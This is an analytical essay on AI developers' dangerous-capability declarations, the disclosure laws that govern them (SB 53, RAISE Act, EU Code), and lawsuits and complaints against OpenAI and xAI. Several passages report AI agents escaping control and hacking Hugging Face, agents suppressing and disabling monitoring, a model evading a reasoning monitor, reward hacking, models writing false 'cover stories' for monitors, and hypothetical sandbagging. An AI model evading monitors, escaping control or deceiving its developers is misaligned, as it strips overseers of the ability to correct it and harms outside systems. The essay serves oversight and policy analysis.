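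METR finished its work at the company before the first amendment and published its assessment before the second, so its work may have influenced both changes. The timing alone does not show that it did.

The prospectus and the system card can both be true, although they seem to contradict each other. The card assesses one released model. The determination concerns the company's progress across models, including future ones, and Anthropic said it was not based on "what we have observed from current models". In the example, Anthropic might measure 28.5 points of progress over the past year and forecast 34 for the next. It could then truthfully write that the current model had not brought the pace to 30 and that it expected the pace to pass 30 in the next year. Neither document claims that AI can replace Anthropic's research staff, and the card says that Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to doing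 so.

An expectation is much harder for outsiders to check than a test result. The prospectus does not identify the future models or give the size or date of the expected acceleration, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not share because of Anthropic's redactions. If progress over the next year fell short of a doubling, Anthropic's forecast would have been wrong, but outsiders could not tell by how much.

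Anthropic also made little effort to publicise the determination. It had announced the ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in a dedicated post, but on 12 November Zinner found no separate announcement of the research determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

The amendment that contained the determination also set a price range of $70 to $78 a share, which would value the company at up to about $1.02 trillion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Investors could read the passage as a warning or as good news, since faster research promises better products. A model's potential to help a terrorist offers no such commercial benefit. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concluded from the original version that automating AI research was the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company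 expected to lose to its rivals if it failed.

That is a reason to doubt the determination, but there are also reasons to take it seriously. METR had independently found an acceleration of about the right size, and a company that misleads investors in a prospectus risks legal liability. Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November with the price range unchanged, and its shares began trading two days later.

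### What the determination obliges Anthropic to do

Anthropic's policy describes plans for working safely at a faster pace of research when the company meets the threshold. It does not require the company to stop or slow its research.

The most ambitious proposal is what the policy calls "eyes on everything". Anthropic would record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". This addresses the danger, described in the prospectus, that people at the company might lose track of how parts of its research work as AI does more of it.

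The policy also contains plans for:

- ambitious research on security;
- systematic checks of whether models behave as intended, including interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and adversarial testing;
- internal testing that finds more jailbreaks than all the participants in its established bug bounties combined;
- risk reports that describe progress on these plans, with outside review.

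Some of these plans are specific enough to check. For example, Anthropic could count the jailbreaks its own staff find and compare them with those found through the bug bounty. Others, such as ambitious security research, are so vague that Anthropic could hardly fail to meet them. Rodriguez says Anthropic planned to take serious steps on security and monitoring by the time it reached the threshold. The determination should therefore have included a list of the completed steps, but the prospectus said only that Anthropic was "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports.

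On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay describing measures the company had taken. It had delayed the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also decided not to use any new model that advances the frontier to help develop more capable models for the first 14 days, except in safety and security work. It was holding back the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if not satisfied with its progress by January.

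The determination did not cause the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in the original prospectus of 26 October, as a postponement of "more than a month" to protect the model's weights from theft. The post complains that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can confirm when training starts, but given the legal risk of a false statement in a prospectus, it accepts that something was probably postponed.

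The 14-day rule addresses the threshold more directly, because it stops each model from immediately helping to build the next. Its effect depends on how often new models arrive. Anthropic completed three unreleased models between July and October, about one every six weeks. If each had triggered the rule, staff would have gone without the newest model for roughly a third of the time, but they could have continued using the previous one. Amodei called the rule an experiment and asked Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. At one model every six weeks, that wait would keep each model out of capability research until after its successor was finished.

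In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that careful management can reduce the risks to an acceptable level, as such measures assume it can. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems, but objects that Anthropic is still racing to build far more powerful ones, which pushes other companies to race as well.

### The promised analysis

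On 5 November McCandlish wrote that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks". The analysis would cover the speed of AI progress inside the company, where Anthropic stood against its scaling policy, and new steps on safety and security. Four days later, the Mythos 5.2 system card also promised more information on overall trends in acceleration.

Anthropic does not appear to have published this analysis by early December. Amodei's essay covers some of the new safety steps but does not replace an account of the evidence. The company declared the threshold met five days after McCandlish's post, before the public had seen the analysis meant to explain that decision. Anthropic could at least state how much acceleration it expects and which baseline it uses. Disclosing them would not reveal to competitors how to speed up their research, and without them nobody can judge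 whether the forecast was reasonable.

### OpenAI's rating of GPT-6.2

A week after Anthropic's determination, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra, but not GPT-6.2 Sol, as High for AI self-improvement. Astra was the first model with this rating that OpenAI released outside the company. Mowshowitz credited OpenAI with admitting the result. He wrote that the company had increased its monitoring and checked the model's alignment, but he did not expect these steps to be enough when it mattered most.

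OpenAI and Anthropic measure different things. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. This threshold measures how much a model helps people with their work, which Anthropic's policy distinguishes from the pace of progress. A model could meet that threshold while OpenAI's overall progress sped up only slightly, for example because researchers lacked computing power for their experiments.

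OpenAI's determination is easier to test in one respect, because it concerns a specific model that people can use, but Anthropic's threshold is more directly tied to the danger. A company that improves its models twice as fast has half as long to make each one safe, regardless of which model caused the speedup.

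## Laws that now require developers to report on dangerous capabilities

When Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made their first declarations in 2025, no American law required them to assess dangerous capabilities or publish the results. California has required both since January 2026, and the European Union and New York have written similar rules. Recent system cards therefore contain both voluntary and legally required statements. None of these laws sets the capability thresholds, so developers still set their own.

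### California's SB 53

California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025. Its strictest duties apply to large developers, which the California Department of Technology describes as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe the thresholds the company uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law does not set those thresholds, so a company could publish one that its models won't reach for years. But breaking a published framework is now illegal, whereas in 2025 it mainly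 risked the company's reputation.

Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new model. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the report must include the results of the developer's risk assessments under its framework and any involvement of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report. So if a large developer finds in testing that a new model has crossed a threshold, it must disclose this on release. The law requires only a summary, so the company decides how much evidence to show.

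SB 53 has a different rule for models that a company uses only internally. A large developer must send summaries of its risk assessments for these models to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Legislators had earlier planned to make these assessments public, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Astra was still unreleased when OpenAI said in August 2026 that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the model, so the company seems to have disclosed publicly what SB 53 would have let it report only to the state.

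The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that are reasonable in the circumstances. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a maximum that legislators cut from $10 million. Data Privacy + Security Insider (2025) lists three grounds for a penalty: failing to publish a required document, making a false statement about risk, and not complying with the company's own framework.

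The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) does not require anyone outside a company to check the company's conclusions. An early draft in the bill's legislative record would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. Illinois's SB 315 appears to go further by requiring annual audits from 2028.

### The EU Code and New York's RAISE Act

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Under the Code, a developer assesses its model for severe risks and sends the results to the EU's AI Office in a model report. Unlike California's release report, which is public, the full European report goes to a regulator.

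OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to satisfy both California and the EU, shows how much freedom developers keep. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. OpenAI wrote its own three-tier scale for each risk except manipulation, where it called its approach "exploratory". In cybersecurity and biology, Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the company's existing definitions of High and Critical almost word for word.

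OpenAI also wrote that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, but this statement does not commit it to doing so again. For Tier 3, OpenAI left out the Preparedness Framework's promise to halt development of a Critical model. It promises only not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable without adding further protections.

The omission matters because OpenAI names the new document as its framework under SB 53. California can penalise a company for breaking its SB 53 framework, but would probably find it harder to enforce a promise that appears only in the older document. The ban on misleading statements might still apply if OpenAI falsely claimed to be keeping that promise.

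New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles California's law. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), developers must publish a framework, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days. They must also publish a report, which can be a system card, when they release a model. Developers send the state confidential summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, normally every three months. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

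The table compares these rules with US securities law, which applies when a company sells shares to the public.

| Law | Must a developer disclose a crossed threshold? | To whom? | Who defines the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, in effect, if a large developer's framework includes it | The public when the company releases the model; the state, confidentially, for internal use | The developer |
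| EU Code of Practice | Yes, in the model report, if the developer has signed | The AI Office | The developer, for kinds of risk named in the Code |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much as in California | The public on release; the state, confidentially, in regular summaries | The developer, in its framework |
| US securities law | Only if it is material to investors | Investors, and so the public | Nobody; the test is what a reasonable investor would consider important |

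### What a company must tell investors

Anthropic declared in a prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Companies have different legal duties for a prospectus than for a system card. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a prospectus misstates a material fact or omits one they needed to avoid being misled. The company can be liable even for an honest mistake.

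Omitting a risk can therefore hurt a company much more than listing one that never materialises, so lawyers include almost every danger they can think of, in broad terms. Investors learn little from a general warning that AI might cause serious harm, because the company would have good reason to include it even if its staff thought the harm very unlikely.

A specific statement deserves more weight than a general warning. In 2021 a US appeals court let investors proceed with a case against Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet had discovered a flaw in the Google+ social network but left its general warnings about security risks unchanged. Describing a risk as hypothetical can mislead investors if the harm has already happened. That may be why Anthropic first wrote that it might fail to notice an acceleration in its research, and a week later wrote that this had already happened.

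The determination depended on a forecast. A US statute protects many companies from lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, but it does not cover initial public offerings. Anthropic therefore had a legal reason not to exaggerate the acceleration. It also had a reason not to stay silent, since investors could have sued if they later found that its staff had expected to meet the threshold. This pressure to disclose exists to protect investors, so a model's ability to help a terrorist matters under securities law only if it could affect the value of the investment.

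### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of violating the law. OpenAI had just begun treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability in cybersecurity. The group alleged that the company did not appear to have added the misalignment safeguards that go with this rating. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or hides its abilities.

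*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified in the system card that these safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in proxy tests, and that its internal experts agreed.

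The reply has a weakness that OpenAI partly acknowledged. The company had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, but it skipped the misalignment safeguards because it had not seen evidence of autonomy. If OpenAI had applied the same caution to autonomy, it would have needed stronger evidence that the model lacked it. The Midas Project similarly argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already ranked first in global tests of autonomous work.

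Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* also objected to the system card's introduction, where OpenAI wrote that it was "activating the associated safeguards". A reader could easily have taken this to mean all the safeguards the framework attached to the rating.

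Even if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI clarified it in the same document that announced the release. SB 53 lets a company change its framework, so OpenAI could have published the narrower rule before the release. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. A company chooses its own plan and then has to follow it and describe it honestly.

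The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and it does not appear to have brought a case over GPT-5.3-Codex. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly put its misalignment safeguards in place, Fortune (2026) reported.

In September the Midas Project made another complaint, this time about OpenAI's newer framework. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not published risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations. OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer framework explains how its practices fit specific legal requirements.

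The missing tiers make little practical difference for cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, and the definitions match, so readers can tell that it is in Tier 3. The gap is more serious for loss of control because the Preparedness Framework has no matching category. OpenAI's description of Tier 2 for loss of control includes the ability to evade a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, and Astra usually evaded such a monitor when OpenAI told it to hide deliberate failures. This is a good reason to want OpenAI to state the tier, though it isn't enough to put Astra in Tier 2, which also requires expert-level work and reliable evasion of several kinds of test.

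### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that OpenAI tested models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days.

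The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. Attorney General Bonta did not need the new law to use OpenAI's safety promises against the company. He alleges that OpenAI violated its own internal policies and told the public that it strictly controlled its experiments, when it had missed signs that agents were escaping.

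The older laws also offer stronger remedies. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. The fines are smaller than the maximum under SB 53, at $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 violations, one for each known incident, the fines would total only $400,000, but they could be much larger if it counted every misled customer separately.

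According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. SB 53 may not have required it to report most of them. Most of the law's categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm (Mayer Brown, 2025). A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. An agent could escape onto the internet and break into another company's computers without clearly meeting any of these conditions.

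CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state seemed to be targeting one company for a problem all the major AI developers have found. He said OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards, and a new system for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. He also said the company had cooperated with Attorney General Bonta, who disputes this and alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and heavily limited records.

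Pusateri's first point has some force, because other developers have also disclosed that their agents broke into real systems. But it is a better argument about fairness than about liability. If OpenAI misled people about its controls, similar technical problems at its competitors would not make its statements accurate. The court has not yet decided whether OpenAI misled people.

### Declarations as evidence

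Bonta uses OpenAI's warnings to argue that the company should have expected the attack. He writes that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and tested models "it knew to be dangerous". He also cites an October report in which OpenAI disclosed that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A High or Critical rating would support the same argument, because it records what the company believed its model could do on a given date.

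A declaration can therefore hurt the developer by showing that it knew about a danger and by triggering promises in its framework that SB 53 makes enforceable. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, the Midas Project had a complaint only because OpenAI had rated the model High. The disputed safeguards would not have applied if OpenAI had rated it lower, which it could have tried to do because it had no definitive evidence either way.

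Laws like SB 53 may lead lawyers to advise companies to say as little as possible about catastrophic risk. Large developers must still publish a report when they release a model, which limits how far they can follow that advice. The good-faith exception also protects a developer that honestly says it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability and is later proved wrong. Anthropic had proposed a law that would ban misleading statements about safety frameworks and let the attorney general seek penalties. Liability can also make statements more accurate. Sam Altman went further than OpenAI's system card when he posted that GPT-5.3-Codex "hits" High, and a company with enforceable duties has good reason to correct such a mismatch.

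Companies have more room to be cautious about what they commit to and disclose where the laws barely apply. They can write vaguer thresholds, promise to do less if a model crosses them, or say nothing in public about an unreleased model. OpenAI's newer framework already promises less than its older one. Less than two months after SB 53 made frameworks binding, Anthropic removed its promise to pause development. It gave competition as the reason, and the timing doesn't show that the law influenced the decision.

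So far, legal risk has not stopped OpenAI from making declarations. After the Midas Project's February complaint, it gave early notice about Astra and then rated the model Critical. The day after California sued, it published its ratings for GPT-6.2, in firmer language than before. It had probably finished most of that system card before the suit, so its next few releases will be a better test of whether the lawsuit changes what it is willing to say.

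Bonta mainly accuses OpenAI of giving false reassurances. He would have had fewer statements to challenge if the company had warned just as clearly about its models but made fewer claims about its controls. The lawsuit therefore gives developers a stronger reason to cut back on promises about safeguards than on warnings about capabilities. Dropping claims they cannot support would be an improvement, but the frameworks would be weaker if developers stopped committing to specific protections.

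## How the cases compare as warnings

The six cases differ in how much the developer claimed, how widely it publicised the claim and what negative consequences the claim had. Reactions ranged from almost none to an export-control order on a later model.

| Case | Strength of the statement | Prominence | Cost to the developer | Outside confirmation | What others did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Precautionary | High: a dedicated post and a press interview | Moderate: extra computing, some users wrongly blocked | Partial: outside experts saw more risk at certain steps | OpenAI made a similar declaration two months later |
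| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Precautionary | High: notice a month ahead, then a detailed system card | Moderate: filters, monitoring and account bans | Partial: SecureBio saw some new abilities; a laboratory trial of models from that period found no clear benefit to novices | A biosecurity non-profit praised the decision |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Alert reached, precautionary on the critical level; Google later found that level not met | Low: page 8 of a model card | Moderate: extra safeguards and limits on use | Partial: interim results from outside testers | Little visible response |
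| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Flat statement about hacking ability, outside the framework | Very high | High: most potential sales of its best model for about nine weeks | Strong: a UK government institute saw complete network attacks | Partners searched for flaws, UK agencies gave advice, and the US put export controls on a successor |
| GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026 | Precautionary, then a determination | High: several posts, the first 27 days before release | High: paused research and costly monitoring | Partial: Irregular saw zero-days but no successful attack on a fully hardened target | Mostly press coverage |
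| Anthropic's pace of research, November 2026 | Determination based on a forecast | Low: an amended prospectus | Low: no duty to slow down | Partial: METR found a speed-up of about the right size | Mostly comment from specialists |

Developers did not give their strongest statements the most publicity. Anthropic, for example, publicised its doubts about Claude Opus 4 far more than its later, stronger determination about the pace of its research.

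The Mythos announcement drew by far the largest response. Anthropic gave up a lot in making it, and it had the best outside confirmation. People could also act on it, since software maintainers can fix flaws and banks can install the updates, whereas hardly anyone outside a company can act on the news that it cannot rule out that its model has crossed a biology threshold. Six cases are too few to show which of these features mattered most.

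### What makes a warning credible

Economists have studied how far to believe someone who knows more than the listener and has something to gain. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed cheap talk, statements that the speaker loses nothing by making and the listener cannot check. They showed that if the two sides want different outcomes, the speaker can convey only broad categories, and fewer of them the further apart their interests are.

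Suppose a model's danger is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The public wants a response as strong as the danger, and the developer always wants one that is 0.1 weaker. The developer can credibly state only whether the danger is above or below 0.7. The public would respond to the milder statement at 0.35 and to the more serious one at 0.85, the midpoints of the two ranges. At a danger of exactly 0.7, the developer wants a response of 0.6, halfway between those two responses. Above that point it prefers the stronger response and below it the weaker one, so it has no reason to lie about which side the model is on. If it gave exact figures, it would gain by understating the danger, and the public would learn to discount them. If it wanted a response at least 0.25 weaker than the public did, the public could learn nothing about the danger from its statements.

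Broad ratings such as High may therefore be about as much as a developer's word alone can support. A developer can convey more only if outsiders can check its evidence or it would face a penalty for lying.

A developer can also make a warning more believable by giving something up to issue it. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) uses the example of employers who cannot see how productive an applicant will be. A degree can reveal this even if it teaches nothing useful, but only if productive people find it easier to earn, because employers can't tell applicants apart by a degree that is equally hard for everyone to get.

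Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview is some evidence that the model was dangerous. A company with a harmless model would have had less reason to hold it back, because it would have lost the same sales without avoiding a disaster or a lawsuit. The evidence would be weaker if Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve many customers anyway, or if it valued the publicity more than the sales. The safeguards on Claude Opus 4 were poorer evidence of danger because, by one of Anthropic's own accounts, it would have added them even if the tests had found the model harmless.

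In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom asked what buyers should infer from a seller's silence. If sellers can prove the quality of their goods, the one with the best goods will do so. Buyers then assume the remaining goods are worse than they had thought, which gives the next-best seller a reason to provide proof too. This continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain by providing proof, and buyers treat silence as a sign of low quality.

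By this reasoning, a developer whose model is far below a dangerous level should want to publish the test results. The argument works only if the seller can easily prove its claims and buyers know that it has the information. If outsiders don't know whether a developer has tested its model, they can't tell whether a developer that publishes nothing has bad results or none at all.

### What a declaration or a silence is worth

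A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a developer's habits matter. Suppose that 20 of every 100 new models are dangerous. A precautionary developer readily declares that a model may have crossed a threshold, while a reluctant one does so only when the evidence is strong.

| | Precautionary developer | Reluctant developer |
|---|---|---|
| Declares when the model is dangerous | 95% of cases | 50% of cases |
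| Declares when the model is safe | 60% of cases | 5% of cases |
| Chance of danger after a declaration | 28% | 71% |
| Chance of danger after silence | 3% | 12% |

Out of 100 models, the precautionary developer declares 67, of which 19 are dangerous and 48 are safe. A declaration therefore raises the chance that a model is dangerous only from 20% to 28%, but just one of the 33 undeclared models is dangerous. The reluctant developer declares 14 models, 10 of them dangerous, and misses the other 10 dangerous ones.

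The reluctant developer's warnings are better evidence that a model is dangerous, but the precautionary developer protects people better. If every declaration leads to safeguards, the precautionary developer safeguards 19 of the 20 dangerous models, compared with 10 for the reluctant one. It also puts unnecessary safeguards on 48 models, while the reluctant developer does so on 4.

A precautionary developer could make its warnings more informative by later publishing a finding on each model, as Google did for Deep Think.

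The reassuring figure of 3% assumes sound tests and honest reports. If dangerous models deliberately failed so many tests that the precautionary developer made declarations for only 60% of them, the same rate as for safe models, the estimate would stay at 20% whether or not the developer made a declaration.

The figure also assumes that the developer tested the model. If a developer has a 50% chance of testing its models as the precautionary one does and a 50% chance of not testing them at all, its silence lowers the estimate only to 16%. A published statement that a model is below the threshold, with the supporting results, is much stronger evidence than silence.

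### Meta, xAI and DeepSeek

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made the best-known declarations, but Meta has made them too. In April 2026, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* concluded that its Muse Spark model would meet the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons if Meta released it without safeguards. Meta added safeguards, judged the remaining risk to be "moderate or lower", and used the model in its Meta AI assistant.

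Meta's wording varies within the report. It writes that the model's abilities are "likely reaching" the category, that the company is "unable to rule out" a material contribution to the harms in its framework, and that the unprotected model "meets" the threshold. These phrases range from a precautionary declaration to a determination. Meta also states early in the introduction that the model is in the "moderate or lower risk" range, which is true of the product with safeguards, but a reader who stopped there would miss the declaration.

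In July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) kept the biological rating for an updated model and added that Meta could not rule out high risk in cybersecurity. The report also gives competing models' scores on the same tests, so readers can compare how developers rate models of similar ability. The scores below are for written biology tests.

| Model | Virology | Human pathogens | Laboratory protocols | Its developer's rating in biology |
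|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 52.0% | 61.9% | 88.0% | High risk before safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.1% | 67.7% | 78.2% | High |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.6% | 62.9% | 88.9% | Below the alert threshold |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower than Muse Spark 1.1 on the virology test but slightly higher on the other two. Meta rated Muse Spark 1.1 as high risk, while Google placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below even its early-warning threshold. Other evidence, such as expert probing, may explain part of the difference, but the written test scores alone don't explain such different ratings.

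The cybersecurity results show a similar mismatch. On CyScenarioBench, which tests long attacks, Muse Spark 1.1 succeeded 0.5% of the time, compared with 26.0% for GPT-5.5 and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Meta still declared that it could not rule out high risk. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better on this test, but Anthropic had no cybersecurity threshold when it announced Mythos in April, so its models had none to cross. Counting declarations is therefore a poor way to find the most dangerous model.

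Elon Musk's company xAI (now also called SpaceXAI) has published safety results but does not appear to have made a prominent declaration about any of its Grok models. On 17 July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had released Grok 4 without publicly disclosing any safety testing, although it had signed the Seoul commitments. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, five weeks later. By April 2026, the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covered CBRN weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation.

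Different definitions explain xAI's low profile better than weaker models do, at least if xAI is right to claim state-of-the-art performance on difficult benchmarks in both cards. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) organises its tests around how models behave, and groups those behaviours into potential for abuse, worrying tendencies such as deceiving users, and skills with both good and harmful uses. A company that asks how a model behaves with its safeguards on can conclude that the model is acceptable because it usually refuses harmful requests. OpenAI and Meta first ask what the model could do without safeguards, which leads to more declarations.

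SpaceXAI and Anthropic also weigh the harms differently. In a post on biology research, SpaceXAI wrote that it considers a model's refusal of useful biological work and the risk of helping someone misuse it "equally serious." Anthropic deliberately set the filters on Claude Fable 5 to block many requests that were probably harmless. With such different priorities, two companies could reasonably make different decisions from the same test results.

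xAI also faces a claim that it tests too little. On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which bought xAI in February, over sexual images that Grok generated. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States Over Grok AI*, the suits allege that the team testing Grok's safeguards had shrunk to two or three people. SpaceX said it had strengthened Grok's protections and continually tests them. The allegation concerns images, so it is only indirect evidence about tests for weapons or hacking.

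The Chinese developer DeepSeek does not appear on METR's December 2025 list of twelve companies with published safety frameworks. A company that hasn't published a threshold can't declare that a model may have crossed it, so outsiders learn almost nothing about DeepSeek's models from its silence. DeepSeek also publishes the weights of its main models, so anyone can run them without the company's filters. If Anthropic is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold, it can add safeguards and still sell the model. A company that releases its weights could respond properly only by withholding them, so it has a stronger reason to avoid the question.

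Meta's tests suggest that at least some such models may be capable enough to matter. Meta compared Muse Spark with three open models on the hardest steps in making a weapon. One of the open models scored 56.3% on the biological steps, compared with 50.0% for Muse Spark, and both scored 92.0% on the practical side of an operation. At least one open model was therefore about as capable on these tests as a model that Meta rated high risk. Meta did not name the open models, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek made this one.

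### The marketing objection

Critics often say that these declarations advertise a model's power. Anthropic's determination about AI-accelerated research did not seem to put off its investors. The company's shares rose 17% on their first day of trading, nine days later, according to Asianet Newsable.

The share price is weak evidence either way, because investors had many other reasons to buy Anthropic and the gain soon disappeared. Anthropic's prospectus is more useful because it was the company's main document for attracting investors. In his review of the first version on thezvi, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". The prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and mostly treated controlling AI as an ordinary technical problem. If Anthropic thought danger impressed investors, it missed an obvious chance to emphasise that danger, although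 legal liability for a misleading prospectus also discourages exaggeration.

Other companies advertise the absence of restrictions. In the document accompanying Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI promises never to "silently downgrade intelligence or fall back to other models". Claude Fable 5 passed hacking questions and certain biology questions to an older model. SpaceXAI evidently expects some customers to dislike such protection, so a declaration that leads to filters can reduce a company's sales as well as attract attention.

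Marketing may partly explain why Anthropic publicised Mythos so heavily, but it doesn't explain the biology declarations well, and those are the most common kind. Few customers would choose a model because it might help a novice make a weapon, and Google reported its doubts about Deep Think far into a model card, where they could do little to increase sales.

### Warnings from inside the companies

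*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their most advanced internal models could be released safely. Mills cited more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the internal debates. They said the models were difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

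The sources described two causes. First, more capable models get better during reinforcement learning at cheating to earn rewards, including by getting around safety measures. Second, researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch this cheating, but the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" that satisfies the monitors.

The claim by Mills's sources goes further than the published test results. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra could usually evade a monitor of its reasoning when told to. The sources told Mills that internal models show patterns of deceptive reasoning during safety work, but she gives no figures for how often this happens and doesn't explain how anyone established that the reasoning was deceptive.

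Staff do not have the same reasons as their employers to make such claims. They might lose their jobs if the company identified them, and those who own shares would lose money if a warning hurt the price. That makes their warnings more credible than a company's advertisement. But a journalist has to rely on the people willing to talk, and anonymous sources face no public penalty if they are wrong. Two dozen people could also be a small minority of those who have worked with the models.

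The report matters most because it concerns internal models, about which the public usually learns little.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic's point about internal models is a good answer to the insiders who want to reserve the strongest models for the companies' own use, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing. However, it doesn't address the employees' fear, also reported in Mills' article, that executives will put profits ahead of safety.

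The reaction is relevant to another objection, that people stop listening when warnings come too often. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026) introduced the story with "AI FUD is back". FUD, short for fear, uncertainty and doubt, refers to scare tactics. The headline adds that the insiders want "everyone leashed".

Good evidence from other fields shows that false alarms can do harm. Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. AI developers now issue many warnings after which nothing visible happens, such as OpenAI's routine High ratings in biology and Google's repeated cybersecurity alerts.

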